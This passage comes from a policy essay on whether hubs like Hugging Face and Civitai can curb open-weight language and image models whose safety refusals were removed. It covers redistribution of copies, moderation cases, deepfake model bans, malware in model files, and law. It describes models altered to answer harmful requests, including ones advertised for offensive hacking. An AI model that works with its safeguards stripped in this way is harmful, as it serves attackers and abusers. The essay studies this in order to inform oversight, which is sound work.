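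- Anyone can see at a glance whether a picture came out as intended, while people who ask a language model for technical help often can't check the answer and have to go by the model's reputation.
- An old image generator can remain good enough for years. Version 1.5 still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues did their study, although some of that was probably automatic traffic. An attacker who stayed with a language model from 2022 would give up far more.

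The last difference suggests that malicious users of language models have less reason to stay with an old permissive release, at least for difficult work. For simple tasks, an old model may be good enough, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 was for people who wanted crude images. Sexual role-play is probably the use most like image generation, since the user can judge the result immediately.

Shared add-ons may have less influence on which language model people use. Someone who switches image generators loses the use of most of their add-ons. Users of language models mostly customise them with written instructions and connected software, which often work with another model after small changes. Once a better language model is available without refusals, they should therefore find it easier to switch than users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

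## What happens when a hub removes a model

When a hub deletes a model, people who wanted to use it for harm can look for another copy, alter a model themselves, settle for a worse one or give up. 10a Labs expects deletion to change little. Each altered model has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, mostly under other people's accounts, so those copies stay up when the hub deletes the original.

Woodward's concern about mass distribution, which he described to Stokel-Walker, is a reason to expect removal to have a larger effect. Deleting a model gives determined criminals some extra work at most, but everyone else depends on what they can easily find. A copy under an obscure name on a small site is still available in 10a Labs' sense, but many unskilled users will never find it.

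The earlier formula shows how both could be right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hub deletes the altered strong model, which scored 37 when removal cost 2. A skilled user makes a new copy at a cost of 10, while an unskilled user has to find a surviving copy at a cost of 20.

| Choice | Before deletion | Skilled user, after | Unskilled user, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model with refusals removed | 37 | 29 | 19 |
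| Weak, permissive model | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Closed model | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The skilled user still prefers the altered strong model, but the unskilled user switches to the weak permissive one, which is less likely to do the job. If the weak model disappeared too, the unskilled user would go back to searching for the strong one and turn to the closed model only if the search cost more than 24. Deleting one model therefore mostly moves people to their next-best option, and how much it achieves depends on which other models the hub leaves up.

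### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Hugging Face also bans sexual content made without explicit consent, and it can delete content and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* dates the policy to April 2025 and had recorded no change to it by October 2026.

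It is unclear whether these rules cover a model that no longer refuses requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* treats publishing any uncensored model on the hub as a violation. Stokel-Walker points out that someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for break-ins, and this reading seems closer to the rules' wording. The clause on malicious code is harder to interpret, because an altered model will write malware if asked, but so will some original releases.

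Hugging Face doesn't check for such models before publication and steps in only when users report them, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This makes the process transparent, but it also lets anyone who wants a copy see that the model may be removed and download it first.

Deletion is the most severe of several options. Hugging Face says it may also make a high-risk model less visible in feeds and trending lists, ask the owner to make it private, or gate it so that users must meet conditions before downloading it. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred to help users and model owners settle conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary".

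In July 2026, 6,500 models on Hugging Face were labelled as altered, about 0.2 percent of the more than 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive says it hosts. Hugging Face could find them by searching for the labels, as anyone can, so the hub's size doesn't explain why they remain. The company has presumably decided that the label alone doesn't justify deletion.

The company has also left up models that clearly break its rules. In December 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities.

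GitHub allows security tools with both harmful and legitimate uses, assumes that people who post them mean well, and restricts them only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. It is stricter about AI tools for making child sexual abuse material, extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. To decide whether a project breaks those rules, GitHub considers the project's context, including how it is configured and marketed.

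In September, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The purchase had not closed by early December, when Nvidia was still aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Huang promised that the hub would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder", but did not mention models with their refusals removed.

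### One deletion in October 2026

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same maker still offered another altered GLM-5.3 on the hub. Users had to accept conditions to download it, and the maker claimed the model refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. The maker also offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1.

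One explanation is that Hugging Face judges a model by its stated purpose, as GitHub partly does. The deleted model's name strongly suggested a violation, while "unrestricted" is ambiguous. But other makers were openly advertising models for offensive hacking, and one said that its model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face may instead have acted on a complaint about one page. It did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed that model and not the others.

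The deletion can't have inconvenienced many attackers, because they could get a similar model from the same maker on the same site. Makers may have learned from it to choose blander names. That would help somewhat if fewer people looking for a hacking model then found one, but a maker can change a name in seconds without changing what the model will do.

### Where deleted models go

The redistributor account disappeared from Hugging Face with its 936 compressed copies, but 10a Labs doesn't say who removed it. It says copies of the models persist elsewhere, but it didn't count how many of the 936 are still available in some form. Probably most are, or soon could be, because the account worked from other people's public originals and anyone can compress those again. To get rid of a model, a hub would have to delete both the maker's account and the redistributor's, because deleting only one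 leaves the other's files up.

Finding every copy of a model is difficult, partly because compression changes the file, so a search for files identical to the original misses compressed copies. If a hub had a 90 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, it would have a 73 percent chance of finding all the copies of a model on three pages (0.9³) and a 35 percent chance for a model on ten. The altered Mistral model described earlier was on 74 pages, including its maker's own, and the chance of finding them all would be about 1 in 2,400. In practice, the odds are better because many copies keep the original's name, at least until their owners learn that the name gets copies deleted.

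Some other hubs import models from Hugging Face, and Hugging Face can't delete those copies. But two-thirds of the models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* were on none of the five other hubs the study checked. If Hugging Face deleted one of those models, someone looking for it would need a less obvious source, such as a small site or a person who had saved a copy.

The best evidence about image generators comes from *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), which searched eight hubs for models advertised for uses that the hubs forbid or restrict. It found 23,947, mostly for sexual images or for copying protected characters, and reported that 41 percent were mirrored from another hub. But it counted each copy as a separate model, and 85 percent of the mirrored ones were on a single archive site that hosts only mirrored models. Without that site, the mirrored share falls to about 9 percent. Image models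 therefore survive deletion largely because one group set out to preserve them.

The archive publishes no content policy and stores most of its files on other sites, chiefly Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Four-fifths of these repositories had no description or an empty one. Hugging Face could therefore disrupt much of the archive by acting against a few hundred accounts, although the archivists could move the files again.

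Some model makers also dislike this copying. Wang and colleagues found four who had filled their models' descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases. The phrases make unauthorised copies easy to trace, and a hub with strict political moderation may delete a copy that contains them.

### Civitai under pressure from payment companies

Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. In May it lost its card processor and had to pause card payments from the 23rd, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. It also banned models that imitate real people, which it blamed on pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

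Wang and colleagues found a surge of models on the archive site on 24 April, the day after the rules changed. It looks more like a backup than the migration from Civitai they describe. The archive copies models from other hubs, so a model's appearance there doesn't mean that its maker had moved. Makers seem to have kept publishing on Civitai at about the same rate, with 451 new models of this kind in April and 446 in May. The April figure may be too low, and the real drop therefore larger, because Civitai had deleted many older models by May 2026, when Wang and colleagues finished collecting data.

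The ban on models of real people had a clearer effect. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. Volunteers had organised the re-uploading in a chat group with hundreds of members, and it was still going on when the article appeared.

Roughly a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared in that one place. This is a minimum, since copies also exist on other sites and private computers. The volunteers probably saved popular models first, so that tenth may account for much more than a tenth of the demand. Even so, most of the deleted models have no known public copy, so the ban has had more effect than 10a Labs' argument implies.

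The surviving models are also harder to find. The volunteers gave them generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name doesn't bring them up, and users have to know about a separate index. This makes almost no difference to someone in the chat group, but a teenager who searches for a singer's name, and who might once have found a model in seconds, may well stop looking. Woodward has this difference in mind, although nobody has counted how many people give up.

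### Whether anyone used the models less

No published study appears to have measured how often people used a refusal-removed language model before and after it was taken off a hub. The redistributor's disappearance would have been a good opportunity to do this. If users simply switch to other copies, downloads of the same models from other accounts should have risen as soon as its 936 copies vanished. Hugging Face has the records to check this, but outsiders would have needed to save the daily download counts beforehand.

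The closest measurement is of finished deepfakes rather than models. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened after one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes closed in May 2025. The site blamed the loss of a critical service provider. The US House of Representatives had passed a bill against such images a week earlier, so the researchers treated the vote and the closure as one event.

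Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other forums for 48 weeks and used activity in the forums' other sections, such as ordinary pornography, to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the closure. Actual activity was at or above the estimate on all three. People posted and requested more deepfakes, and some forums gained new contributors. The researchers conclude that the closure moved activity to other sites instead of reducing it.

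The evidence that activity moved is stronger than the evidence that total activity didn't fall. The study measured the three forums' gains, but not whether they matched the closed site's losses. AI image tools were also spreading quickly in 2025, which could have increased deepfake posts relative to other pornography even if the site had stayed open. On one forum, the increase began before the vote.

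A forum that has been shut down may be easier to replace than a deleted model. Its users can post the same pictures on another site the same day, while a user who has lost a model needs either a surviving copy or the skill to make one. But as Wagner and Cetinic point out about Civitai's ban, deleting a model doesn't remove copies already on users' machines or in private channels. Deletion therefore most affects people who haven't yet downloaded the model.

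### Where else someone could intervene

Most makers of altered models have published only one, so suspending a maker usually removes very little. Suspending the few prolific makers would slow the supply of new alterations, but others could use the free tool to take their place. Novelists, security testers and researchers would also lose access to the removed models. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, 何 (2026) reports that Woodward agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws, while Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Arditi would like people to be able to customise models without removing nearly every safeguard.

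10a Labs calls redistributors the ecosystem's narrowest point, because a handful of accounts make most of the compressed copies. Suspending those accounts would harm lawful users, since the accounts also compress ordinary models for home use. A hub could instead ask redistributors to stop converting altered models but let them continue with the rest, which would harm lawful users much less. The effect might not last, because the big redistributors grew through automation and persistence, which others could copy.

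**Default listings in local runners.** If Ollama removed the popular family of altered models from its library, new installations that fetch it by name would fail until someone changed the instructions. A competent developer could do that in minutes, but many of these projects are obscure and may have no maintainer. The removal would mostly affect people who did not set out to do harm. If the family's 499 applications resemble the others 10a Labs found, about 125 are explicitly malicious and about 375 are ambiguous.

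The operator of a hosted service can end access for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it retired its Davinci models. This matters most for large models such as GLM-5.3, because few people can run them privately. It matters less for image generators, which many people can run at home, although Wang and colleagues found two companies renting out access to 3,930 of the models they studied. Ending access would mostly harm lawful users without powerful computers. The operator also has to be willing to do it. The company that commissioned the altered Mistral model sells several others and advertises their lack of restrictions.

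Malicious users can also reach hosted models through other software. 10a Labs found 110 projects that mention Telegram, many of which put an altered model behind a chatbot on the messaging app. People who use these chatbots need no technical skill and may not know which model they are talking to. Deleting the model from a hub would not affect a bot that already had its own copy, but Telegram could close the bot's account.

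A hub could hide altered models from search results or gate access to them without deleting anything. Lawful users could still get them, but with some inconvenience and perhaps without anonymity. Casual users, the group that concerns Woodward, are the most likely to be put off.

However, makers respond to such measures by changing the labels. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for common coded words for abusive image models and found more than 29,000 models, although they warn that the words alone don't prove a model's purpose. Labels also help people who want to avoid altered models. If makers were afraid to call these models "uncensored", a company could pick one by mistake for its customer chatbot, and researchers would have more trouble counting them.

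Of these measures, gating and lower visibility seem to offer the best balance for small models, because they mainly hinder people who were not looking very hard. For the largest models, it would probably be more effective for hosting companies to refuse to host them. Neither approach would stop a determined attacker with money.

### Malware in model files

Downloading a model from a stranger is risky because some model files can run hidden code when a user loads them. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (November 2026) presents a way to detect such models from their behaviour as they run. It also describes four real cases of malware, all of which the researchers reported to Hugging Face. One contained a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Hugging Face deleted that model within two days.

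The quick removal contrasts sharply with the thousands of altered models that stay up, but deciding to remove a file with a reverse shell is much easier. The file harms whoever loads it, so the hub doesn't have to guess what users intend, and lawful users lose nothing when the hub removes it.

People looking for models with their refusals removed may be especially exposed to malware. They often download from accounts they know nothing about, and someone who wants a model for crime is unlikely to report an infected file to the police. A rational malicious user would add this risk to *k*, the cost of getting and running a model, making a closed service or an original release slightly more attractive.

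It isn't known whether the risk deters anyone. Users could just as well turn to established accounts with a reputation to protect. The concentration of downloads that Sokhansanj found is consistent with that but could have other causes.

If trust does matter, deleting a well-known redistributor would leave its users to choose among unfamiliar accounts, and criminals could upload infected files under the names of the missing models. Those files would infect the computers of novelists and security testers as well as those of some would-be offenders.

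### What the law requires

American and British law deals mainly with what people publish, which makes it hard to apply to models. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro explain that the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Covered platforms must promptly remove such images when notified. Model weights are not an image of anybody, so the Act doesn't obviously require a hub to delete a model that can make one, and it doesn't apply to a language model that will write malware.

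Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. In March 2025, the regulator, Ofcom, began an enforcement programme that required a wide range of sites to submit risk assessments. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, the Act's duties rest on existing criminal law. Their application to a particular model therefore depends on whether publishing it is a crime. The answer may differ between a model built for child abuse images and one that merely answers every question.

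In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives some protection to people whose models a hub deletes. Under Hugging Face's policy, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, users who still disagree with a moderation decision can take it to a certified out-of-court dispute settlement body. A maker of altered models could challenge a deletion this way, which gives the hub a reason to write clearer rules than it has now.

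Hugging Face's own policy places the most direct duty on people who alter models. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk that it could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as a rule for Australian users. Removing a model's refusals increases that risk, so a strict reading would rule out many altered models, at least from Australian makers, but there is no sign that Hugging Face reads the rule that way.

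The US government has been reluctant to restrict open weights more generally. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* explains that in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended against limiting their availability, but left room for restrictions if specific risks later justified them. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan treats open-weight models as a strategic asset. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, an executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release.
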